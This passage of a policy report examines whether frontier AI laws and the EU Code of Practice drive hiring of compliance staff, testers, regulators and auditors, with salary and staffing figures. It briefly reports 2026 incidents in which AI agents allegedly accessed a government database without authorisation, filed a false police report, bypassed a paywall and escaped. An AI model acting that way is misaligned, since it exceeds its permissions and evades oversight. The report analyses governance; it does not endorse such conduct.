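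Several writers on AI governance favour some separation of roles. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* favours giving each of the three lines its own role. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a team inside the company that checks its risk management over time. It also notes that a model can cause harm before its release, through misuse by staff, theft or its own autonomous actions, so a check only at launch would come too late for some risks. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, goes furthest and calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information. They would examine both a company's models and how it makes safety decisions, with four levels of assurance.

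Anthropic had separated some of these jobs before the law required the work. In 2024, it wanted its risk manager to work with a Compliance Team and an Alignment Stress Testing Team, and to give the board confidence that the company was reducing catastrophic risks. Its AI Compliance Officer now presents material risks to the board directly. Its testers are also somewhat separate from the model's builders. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, seen in March 2026, places the Frontier Red Team in the company's Policy organisation. This may protect testers from pressure to ship a product, though a policy department has its own interest in how the company looks to governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, also provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports.

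The argument for combining the two jobs is that a reviewer who does not understand a test cannot review it. A compliance officer with a banking background could confirm that the 46% result was below the threshold, but would probably not think to ask how the scoring program treated refusals. In its account of the three lines model, Deloitte says the second line should have a deep understanding of AI-specific risks, while it expects only a baseline understanding from the managers who run AI systems. The reverse is likely in a frontier AI company, because the people who know most about a new model's dangerous capabilities are usually the ones who build and test it.

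Deloitte's point supports hiring better reviewers but does not require merging the teams. The strongest support for a joint team comes from practice at OpenAI, where the Head of Preparedness is responsible for tests, safeguards and changes to the framework, and makes sure that results reach the people deciding on a launch. One person can therefore follow a result from the test question to the safeguard it calls for, without information being lost in handovers. But that person would also be judging their own team's work, and if the tests missed a danger, they would have less chance of noticing and more reason not to look. OpenAI may have other people who check the team's conclusions, since a job advertisement would not necessarily mention them.

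Separate reviewers also have drawbacks. They are expensive and slow down releases, and a weak reviewer may give executives more confidence than the evidence supports. Little direct evidence shows that internal audit makes AI developers safer, so both sides rely mostly on reasoning and on experience from other industries.

The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different steps. Understanding matters most in designing a test and interpreting its result, while independence matters most in deciding whether the result is good enough for a release. A company could let one team run both research tests and required tests, and leave the final judgement to someone outside that team who does not answer to the head of research or product. Measure 8.1 of the Code lends some support to this arrangement by putting risk monitoring under an executive who runs neither research nor product.

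That executive would still need at least one person who can read the transcripts and find the 30 refusals. People with that skill can apply for research jobs, which started at $310,000 at OpenAI in January 2026. If the company pays its reviewers compliance salaries, it may struggle to hire anyone who can tell when the researchers are wrong.

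## Did the rules cause the hiring, and would it continue without them?

The rules probably caused some hiring of lawyers and compliance staff, but they explain little of the hiring of testers. Developers were already testing their most capable models before the rules applied, and they had other reasons to hire, such as customer demands and the agent incidents of 2026. No company is known to have published how many people it hired because of a law, so the evidence is indirect.

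### Four tests of the link

If the rules caused the hiring, jobs should appear around the legal dates, and the advertisements should name the laws. The jobs should also be near the regulators, and companies the rules don't cover should hire differently.

The dates fit fairly well with the rules having caused the hiring. Of the five jobs in the earlier table whose advertisements name a law, four appeared between April and August 2026, around the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August. The fifth was Anthropic's first Dublin compliance job, which it was advertising just before the EU duties began in August 2025. But most of these dates are when someone saw an advertisement, and older advertisements are more likely to have disappeared. Anthropic's 2024 advertisements for a risk manager and an evaluations manager also predate all four rule sets.

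Anthropic's documents are better evidence than its advertisements. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and found that Anthropic maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, so the first came out just before California's SB 53 took effect. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which closely follows the wording of the law. It is hard to see why Anthropic would have written a second framework without the law, so the law almost certainly created the work of drafting and updating it.

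At least seven of the 26 legal, compliance and document jobs name a law. This shows that the employers had the law in mind, but they might have hired someone anyway. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of US privacy job postings from summer 2025, found widespread AI duties but warned that references to AI may be becoming common in professional advertisements generally. An advertisement's failure to name a law also proves little, as OpenAI's near-copy of an Anthropic advertisement showed.

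The location of the jobs is limited evidence that EU law caused the hiring. Anthropic put its AI Compliance Officer and a regulatory lawyer in Dublin, which suggests that EU law influenced both posts. But many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, where Irish regulators supervise them on privacy and online content, and Anthropic's Dublin lawyer works mainly on online content. None of the jobs in the table was in Brussels, where the AI Office is. OpenAI wants its main expert on the EU AI Act in San Francisco.

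Comparing companies inside and outside the rules would tell us more, but we can't do that here because the advertisements come from four developers that all signed the Code's safety chapter. Anthropic accounts for 14 of the 26 jobs, OpenAI for seven, xAI for three and Google DeepMind for two. Their legal duties are similar, so much of the difference probably comes from company policy, how each company words its advertisements, or how many lawyers it already had. Comparing developers just above and just below one of the legal thresholds would be fairer, but too few companies are near either threshold for the result to mean much.

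The privacy study offers a rough comparison with employers in general, which were already giving privacy staff AI duties before California passed SB 53. Some may have been preparing for other AI laws, but the frontier rules cover too few companies to explain most of those added duties.

### Testing before and after the Code

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures with the Code's requirements on elicitation and outside evaluators. The table combines the two comparisons.

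| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported | Outside evaluators reported | Longest outside access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes, but not named | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok-4 | No | Yes, but not named | More than five weeks |
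| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No | A Chinese government-linked academy | Not given |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | No | Not given |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | Not given |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | No | No | Not given |

"No" means only that the institute found no mention, so a company may have tested without saying so. The three developers that reported elicitation methods had all signed the Code, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. Much of the practice is older than the Code, however, so the Code may not explain the difference. Google's outside testers used a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 05-06, apparently from May 2025, two months before the Commission published the Code. The Future of Life Institute also noted that Anthropic's arrangement for not storing outside evaluators' data matched the practice it had recorded in July 2025.

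An earlier study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), compared a draft of the Code with companies' own documents. For most of the draft's safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove that the companies met the measures, but they suggest that the drafters wrote down much of what leading developers already did. Companies that already tested their models probably found it easier to sign the Code.

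The Code did raise the standard on some points. OpenAI gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 continuous access for no more than three weeks before release, less than the Code's example of 20 business days. Matching that example for later models would mean at least another week of work for the evaluators and the staff who support them.

The Code also matters for developers that relied on public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's systemic risk categories and found that none tested the capabilities central to losing control of a model. OpenAI had already brought in METR to test GPT-5 for rogue replication and sabotage, so the Code probably added little to OpenAI's work on this risk. A developer without such tests would have to design some or pay a specialist to do so.

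The gaps were larger in governance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The scores reflect what companies wrote down, so some may have had auditors they did not mention. Still, the Code describes both an independent risk executive and an audit function, so it is more likely to have created jobs in governance than in testing.

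External assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks also remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Illinois's yearly audit will therefore require work that few people were doing.

California's SB 53 adds less for a company that already follows the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how little it can add. METR drew the August version mainly from the Code, then revised it in November for SB 53. The main additions to the table of contents are sections on internal-use risk reports and a changelog. A real company would also have to check its public statements and run a whistleblower channel, and METR's document does not measure that work.

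### Other reasons to hire

Developers needed people to run their voluntary frameworks before the law required frameworks. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice", while the heavier bills failed. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law to inform legislators as they debated the main state bills. The companies' practices therefore shaped the laws, and both create the same kinds of jobs. Anthropic would probably employ a programme manager for its Responsible Scaling Policy even if SB 53 had failed.

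A company can weaken its voluntary promises, and then it needs fewer people to keep them. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentage is uncertain because one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework, because the company has to justify the change publicly.

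The effect of the rules on hiring is hard to separate from the effect of company growth. A growing developer needs more lawyers and compliance staff for contracts, privacy and employment, and growth can also take it past the revenue threshold in the state laws. Comparing a developer's compliance job advertisements with all its job advertisements would help, but would require complete records of both.

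Customers also create compliance work. OpenAI's November 2026 advert for a job on audits and controls includes leading customer and certification audits as well as internal ones, and lists knowledge of PCI DSS, a security standard for handling payment cards, as helpful. At least three of the nine compliance programme jobs, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, are mainly about proving the company's security practices to outsiders. Those jobs would probably exist without any frontier AI law.

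The agent incidents of 2026 are the hardest cause to rule out. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the first ones in July, days or weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so a job advertised in August could be a response to the incidents or to the new powers. After its incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is far more people than all the advertisements in the earlier table sought, and job boards would not show the move because the engineers already worked at the company.

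The incidents also led to lawsuits under older laws. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on behalf of four advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. It alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Whether or not these claims are true, defending against them requires lawyers and good records. The plaintiffs rely on California's general law on unfair business practices, so this work would continue even if the state repealed SB 53.

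In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, according to the Associated Press. The accord came after most of the job advertisements, so it cannot have caused them, but it gives companies another reason to keep the staff they hired.

### How many jobs did earlier laws create?

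The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer to monitor their compliance. In 2016, the International Association of Privacy Professionals forecast that the law would require at least 28,000 officers in Europe and the United States, then raised its estimate to 75,000 worldwide. By 2019, it estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer. The first forecast was probably far too low, although the figures are not directly comparable, because one officer can serve several organisations and some officers already worked for the organisation in another job.

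The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and many also had to pay an auditor to check them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, estimated that this would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year, excluding the auditor's fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies after the first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million. Those companies were much larger than the typical listed company, with average revenue of about $5 billion. But only months earlier, the association had found that companies expected to spend $3.14 million, so even companies preparing for the work had underestimated its cost by more than a quarter.

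That $4.36 million consisted of about $1.34 million for internal costs, $1.72 million for outside costs such as consultants and software, and $1.30 million for auditors. If frontier developers divided their spending the same way, their own job advertisements would show less than a third of the demand, and most of the rest would appear at law firms, consultancies and auditors. A 2009 SEC survey found that average costs for companies that needed an auditor's check had dropped by 19% after regulators relaxed the requirements in 2007. Some of the first year's work was also setting up controls, which companies did not have to do again.

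These laws are a poor guide to the size of frontier AI hiring because they covered many employers, while the Code's safety duties cover few. If 15 providers, the top of the drafters' estimate, each hired 20 people to meet the rules, the total would be 300. Even if the true total were five times higher, it would be 1,500. The figure of 20 is an assumption, because no developer has published one.

A company can meet much of the GDPR with one officer and standard documents, but a frontier developer needs new evidence for each major model. Cost is less likely to limit hiring, because even several million dollars is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A shortage of people who understand both the tests and the rules may limit it more.

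### Could Congress or the EU remove the demand?

As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides the state frontier AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department formed it in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May that several other steps in the order had stalled.

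In March, the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The administration has had more success against bills that had not yet passed. In February, it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate opposing a bill similar to SB 53, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor plans to try again.

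The main federal bills would replace the state duties rather than simply abolish them. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but required large developers to publish a framework and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Illinois will require only one audit a year, so the draft would have reduced the number of rule sets but increased the auditors' work.

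The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, also requires independent audits, along with risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would have barred states from adding duties in these areas. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the bill, outlined the revision that would spare stricter state laws, but the full text was not yet public at the end of the month. If it passed in that form, a developer could face both federal and state audits unless regulators accepted one for the other.

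Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so an override without new duties is unlikely. Lau and colleagues report that the new version of the bill would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. But Congress may not act soon. Keith reported that two of the three speakers on a 1 December panel did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year.

The EU has postponed some of the AI Act, but not the duties for general-purpose models. In July 2026, National Law Review reported that a package taking effect that month delays the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. They will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission could raise the 10^25 threshold, as the Code's drafters suggested. That would reduce demand for staff at companies well behind the frontier, but the leading developers would still be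 covered.

A developer that sells in Europe would therefore keep most of its compliance work even if Congress overrode every state law. The US lawyer whom Anthropic wants to handle SB 53 filings would have less to do, while the AI Compliance Officer in Dublin would still have EU rules to work on. If the EU rules disappeared too, the jobs most at risk would be those that exist mainly to deal with regulators. Developers would probably keep most of their testers, who were there before the rules.

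### Could software do the work?

OpenAI wants whoever it hires as audits and controls manager to use Codex, its coding agent, to "automate assurance work", including checking evidence, matching controls to the rules they serve, sorting requests, monitoring and reporting on fixes. It also wants the manager to improve the underlying system so that the next audit is easier. Part of the job is therefore to reduce the compliance work that people have to do later.

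Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that junior jobs would go first. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational companies. They used the timing of software purchasing reviews to isolate the effect of adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After one year, adoption reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% at companies that adopted it because of a review. The fall was mostly in junior roles that involve the most coding, and the companies shifted hiring towards more experienced workers.

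*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found a similar pattern across American public companies. It measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with the total use of AI agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, mostly in non-senior jobs. This is a correlation, and the measure relies on investors correctly judging which companies agents will affect. Neither study looks specifically at compliance staff.

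Many of the advertised compliance jobs are senior, so software may affect them less than it affects the small teams these hires might otherwise have built. The AI Compliance Officer's "small team", for example, could be two people and a set of agents that collect evidence.

The laws also give some tasks to people, such as answering New York's questions and signing the Illinois audit report. Software could check whether a test result was missing, but an executive would still have to decide whether a model that scored 14 points above a novice baseline was safe to release, and take responsibility if the decision was wrong. OpenAI asks for tools that preserve human review. If an AI model checks the records of its own developer's safety tests, a regulator will want to know who checked the model that did the checking.

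## Who is being hired to check the developers?

Regulators need staff who can judge what developers send them. The European Commission, the California Attorney General and two New York offices have all been recruiting. The EU Code of Practice and the Illinois audit also create work for evaluators and auditors outside government.

### The EU AI Office

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter publicly asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit, which supervises the most capable models, to 100 staff. They also wanted 200 people working on the AI Act as a whole. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, takes both figures from another group of AI experts and does not explain the calculation.

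The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people in late September 2026, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Counts from just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gave 37. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). On any of these counts, the unit has about 40% of the staff that the drafters wanted.

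The gap for the Act as a whole is similar. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). That is just over a third of 200, although other parts of the Commission may do some work on the Act. The Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts across the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Even if every new recruit joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel them, according to its call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

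AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was expanding by 38 people. This number is close to both the size of the safety unit and the number of posts planned for 2027, so it may well refer to one of them, and adding it to the 71 could count the same people twice.

The EU AI Office has grown but has missed its own hiring targets. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss put its total staff at about 85, with about 30 working on the Act, and argued for more than 200 (Voss (2024), *Getting serious about AI rules*). According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In August 2026, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to the Swedish article *EU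 blir världens AI-polis* in Dagens PS.

Whether the safety unit's 40 people are too few depends on how many companies they supervise. If there are 15 providers, the top of the drafters' estimate, the unit has fewer than three people for each, and each provider's Model Report covers at least four specialised risks. If there are five, it has eight people for each. Most outside estimates of the staff needed are well above the current number. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement, so it probably assumed more inspections than the Commission intends to make.

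### Whom the Commission wants

The Commission's call for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals closed on 8 September 2026. The technology specialists will build and run evaluations of general-purpose models and join investigations, so the AI Office wants its own testers as well as people who can interpret developers' results. The call lists ten kinds of technical background, including model evaluation, security, auditing, computer chips and forecasting. Operations specialists will track each provider's correspondence and notice inconsistencies or missed deadlines. They will often deal with the compliance staff developers have hired to meet those deadlines.

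Applicants must be EU citizens, have a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language and pass a standard Commission test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years. Applicants first join a database, and the Commission may invite promising candidates to take the test or attend an interview when a post becomes vacant.

The publication Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring took several months and that some applicants took other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few AI experts have a European nationality, and that those in demand often move to the United States or to other European cities.

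The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own headhunters, who have travelled to California to approach people, and it pays technical staff much more than other government employers do. It can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In August 2025, it had about 250 employees, of whom about 90 were technical. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. AISI has a larger technical team than the AI Office, but it has no law to enforce and cannot fine anyone.

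The AI Office was also slow to fill its senior posts. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to tportal. He is a long-serving official with a background in telecoms policy and a doctorate in neuroscience, but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, to what seems to be the same job. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, but the staff counts probably exclude it.

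### California and New York

California's Attorney General advertised two jobs relevant to SB 53 in spring 2026. The technical adviser needed at least three years of technical experience after college, and the technology attorney needed a licence to practise law in California. This is a small start, but the office has less to do than the AI Office because it has no Model Reports to assess. Its main task under the law is to sue developers that violate their own frameworks or mislead the public. That work requires someone who can tell whether a developer ran the test it promised, and lawyers who can prove violations in court.

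New York divides the work between two offices. One of them, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services. It handles registration and incident reports and has a reported budget of $9 million. At an assumed $250,000 a year per employee, including benefits and office costs, that would pay for 36 people, about as many as the AI Office's safety unit had in July. DIGIT may spend some of the money on outside experts and computer systems.

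DIGIT is far from that size. Applications for the deputy director's job closed on 7 April 2026. On 21 September, Governor Hochul announced the appointment of Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The registration portal opened seven weeks later. Other staff in the department with experience of technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and Hochul promised more full-time staff within months.

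Attorney General Letitia James announced the other office, an AI safety unit known as ASSET, on 17 November. It will bring cases under the RAISE Act and similar laws, help other investigators in her office and propose policies. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit and that hiring has begun. The number of posts is not public.

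Much of New York's testing capacity may end up at a university. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reported. It has $55 million in donations and capital, about six times DIGIT's reported budget, though the $55 million is not an annual sum and some of it may pay for buildings or equipment. The RAISE Act does not require developers to have outsiders test their models, so the centre may have to rely on public versions of models or on developers' cooperation.

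### What the public jobs pay

The table compares public jobs with the closest developer jobs. The Dublin salary is converted at $1.18 to the euro, the rate implied by Transformer's conversions. Figures are for salary alone except where the table mentions equity.

| Work | Public job | Pay | Developer job | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | California Attorney General, technical adviser | $114,000–153,000 | OpenAI, Researcher, Preparedness | $310,000–460,000 plus equity |
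| Legal | California Attorney General, technology attorney | $144,000–193,000 | Anthropic, Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US | $335,000–385,000 |
| Programme management | New York, deputy director at DIGIT | $172,787–213,995 | Anthropic, Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | $190,000–235,000 |
| Several kinds | AI Office, 2025 advertisements | $55,000–120,000 | Anthropic, AI Compliance Officer, Dublin | About $236,000–301,000 |

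The lowest salary for OpenAI's researcher is more than twice the highest for California's technical adviser. The jobs differ, since the adviser would not necessarily design tests, but someone qualified for the OpenAI job would take a large pay cut to work for the state. The gap is smaller for lawyers, but Anthropic's lowest salary is still $142,000 above the highest for the state's attorney.

New York's and Anthropic's pay ranges for programme managers overlap. A deputy director at the top of the state's range would earn more than a new programme manager at the bottom of Anthropic's. This comparison slightly overstates how well the state pays, because the deputy director runs the implementation of a law, while the programme manager does not run a department.

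EU staff pay little tax, so the difference in take-home pay between Brussels and Dublin is smaller than the table shows. But equity widens the gap, because a government cannot offer shares. Technical staff at the leading companies can earn packages worth more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list on the stock market, which would make their shares easier to sell. The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules might also require a recruit from a developer to sell any shares in that company before supervising it.

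Candidates consider more than pay. A regulator can demand documents that outside researchers never see, and some people would rather enforce rules than comply with them. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which shows that governments can sometimes hire staff away from developers.

### How many outside evaluators does the Code need?

By a rough calculation, the Code's requirement for independent external evaluators creates demand for about 44 people. This assumes that 15 providers each release two flagship models a year, and that each model needs an outside test for each of the four risks signatories must consider, which makes 120 tests. If each test takes a team of four people 20 business days, and a team works 220 days a year, one team can do 11 tests a year, so 11 teams could do them all.

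Forty-four is a small number, but the work would not arrive evenly, and a team that tests for biological weapons cannot easily switch to testing for cyberattacks. Each risk would need about three teams. If four developers launched models in the same month, one might find no biology team free and use the Code's exception for companies that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The total would rise if developers wanted more than one opinion, or fall if many models qualified as similarly safe.

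Several organisations already do this kind of work, including the nine that OpenAI named as testers of GPT-5. Some may not meet the Code's standards on expertise, experience and security for each risk. AISI can choose which models it tests, and EU companies cannot require it to test theirs.

The Code's requirement of financial independence from the developer may reduce the supply further. A small testing company that earned half its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it, while a large consultancy could easily absorb the loss of the same contract. But the small specialist groups have most of the experience of testing frontier models, so a developer may have to choose between a clearly independent evaluator and a clearly expert one, unless public money or donations support the specialists.

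Outside evaluators are also limited by their access to models. In 2025, some had less time with models than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's first formal questions covered outside evaluations, so the Commission should learn what access evaluators received, though it may not publish the answers.

### Audit firms or evaluation groups?

Illinois's yearly audit requires different skills because the auditor mostly reads documents and questions staff, and does not have to retest the model. The auditor has a legal right to see unredacted documents, which is firmer access than most outside evaluators have had.

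Accounting and consulting firms are more likely than evaluation groups to get this work. They already follow generally accepted auditing standards and assess internal controls, and they can hire specialists to meet the requirement for technical expertise. Some will have conflicts of interest, for example if they already advise a developer on the compliance programme they would have to audit. An evaluation group could be excluded for the same reason if it had tested a model for the developer, because it would be checking whether its own test met the promises in the framework.

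Few companies will need the audit. CSIS counted three models above the state laws' threshold in May 2026, so there might be fewer than ten audits in 2028 unless many more developers cross it. That is little business for a large firm and could discourage firms from training specialists. Federal audit requirements or the voluntary White House accord could enlarge the market. A few audit firms could plausibly lead the work and subcontract technical questions to evaluation groups, so both would rely on the same specialists.

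California's Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it. There is no reliable count of AI auditors now, and a register would provide one, but enrolment alone would not prove that an auditor could judge a dangerous capability evaluation. SB 53 does not require audits, so the register would not by itself give frontier developers a reason to hire an auditor.

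An early version of Senate Bill 813 would go further by letting the Attorney General approve private expert bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and by giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Companies would pay for that protection, so the bill would create demand for certifiers without a mandate. It would also give certifiers a reason to be lenient, since developers could choose the body with the easiest standards. Neither bill became law in 2025.

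### Do they all compete for the same people?

Government offices and AI developers largely recruit technical testers from the same pool. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office, and Simon Möller came to the office from Google. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, and Jade Leung went there from OpenAI. The Commission's description of an AI safety specialist covers model evaluation, red teaming and safety monitoring, and would fit many applicants for testing jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. The safety chapter's drafters called the market for world-class talent interested in government work "extremely tight".

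Even these employers do not recruit from quite the same group. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, so an American evaluator who leaves OpenAI may join AISI but not the AI Office. The supply can also grow, since the Commission will consider general software engineers with a demonstrable interest in AI and social scientists who can run experiments. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists can come from universities, hospitals or defence and work alongside experienced testers.

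Lawyers come from a much larger profession. The Commission's legal officers need two or three years of experience, depending on their degree, in EU digital, competition or product safety law, along with some knowledge of the AI Act. California did not list AI experience as a requirement for its attorney, and New York Attorney General Letitia James chose the head of her unit from lawyers who had already worked for her office. Developers can still outbid a regulator for a particular lawyer, but the regulator has more candidates to hire instead.

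The pool of candidates for programme and operations jobs is wider still. The Commission accepts people who have coordinated work in any comparable institution, and its paralegals can have a background in document management or business administration. Developers also recruit compliance staff from other regulated industries, so for these jobs developers and regulators compete with banks and hospitals more than with METR.

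The AI Office could therefore grow to nearly 200 people by hiring lawyers and administrators and still have too few staff who can judge the quality of a biology test. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Those skills are useful after a summer in which AI agents escaped, but the emphasis on cybersecurity suggests that the office has fewer specialists in biological weapons or in the manipulation of people. For those risks, it may depend most on what developers and their evaluators report.

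## Does compliance hiring strengthen safety work or draw people away from research?

Few people can design a dangerous-capability evaluation and judge its result, and developers, regulators and outside evaluators all want to hire them. If they spend their days on filings, they can't do research on evaluation. But a test result achieves little if nobody in the company has to act on it, and legal duties make acting on it part of someone's job.

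### What a duty can protect

The clearest example of a rule producing safety work comes from a voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic's policy required strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) once its models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of this requirement, researchers developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and make sure that partners offering the models ran them too.

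Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He works for the company and led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, so he is not neutral. Much of the work he describes was coordination, which a programme manager could do without running tests.

A legal duty should have a more lasting effect than a voluntary one. In December 2025, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning safety commitments "quietly" as models improve or competition grows. A new chief executive who wanted to cut the testing team would have to keep the promises in the published framework or change them in public. But the law does allow such changes. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation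 accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments, but calls "mere transparency" insufficient.

The EU's Code of Practice protects testing more directly by requiring adequate staff and computing power and giving 20 business days as an example of the time for each evaluation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could add a similar promise to its voluntary policy by committing to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company meaningfully more accountable. The Code sets no fixed minimum, and a developer that hires outside evaluators may rely on the evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff.

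The Code also connects compliance to research. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory must keep its framework at least state of the art, and must update its Model Report if better evaluation methods seriously undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. If a university group published a much better test of bioweapons knowledge, several developers could therefore have to recheck their results.

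That effect is weaker if nobody agrees on what the state of the art is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that evaluators' results are hard to compare because no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities. The Forum's members benefit from flexible rules, but the METR result discussed below supports its claim. The Code also encourages signatories to share methods, so a few researchers could develop methods for many companies.

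### What compliance work can displace

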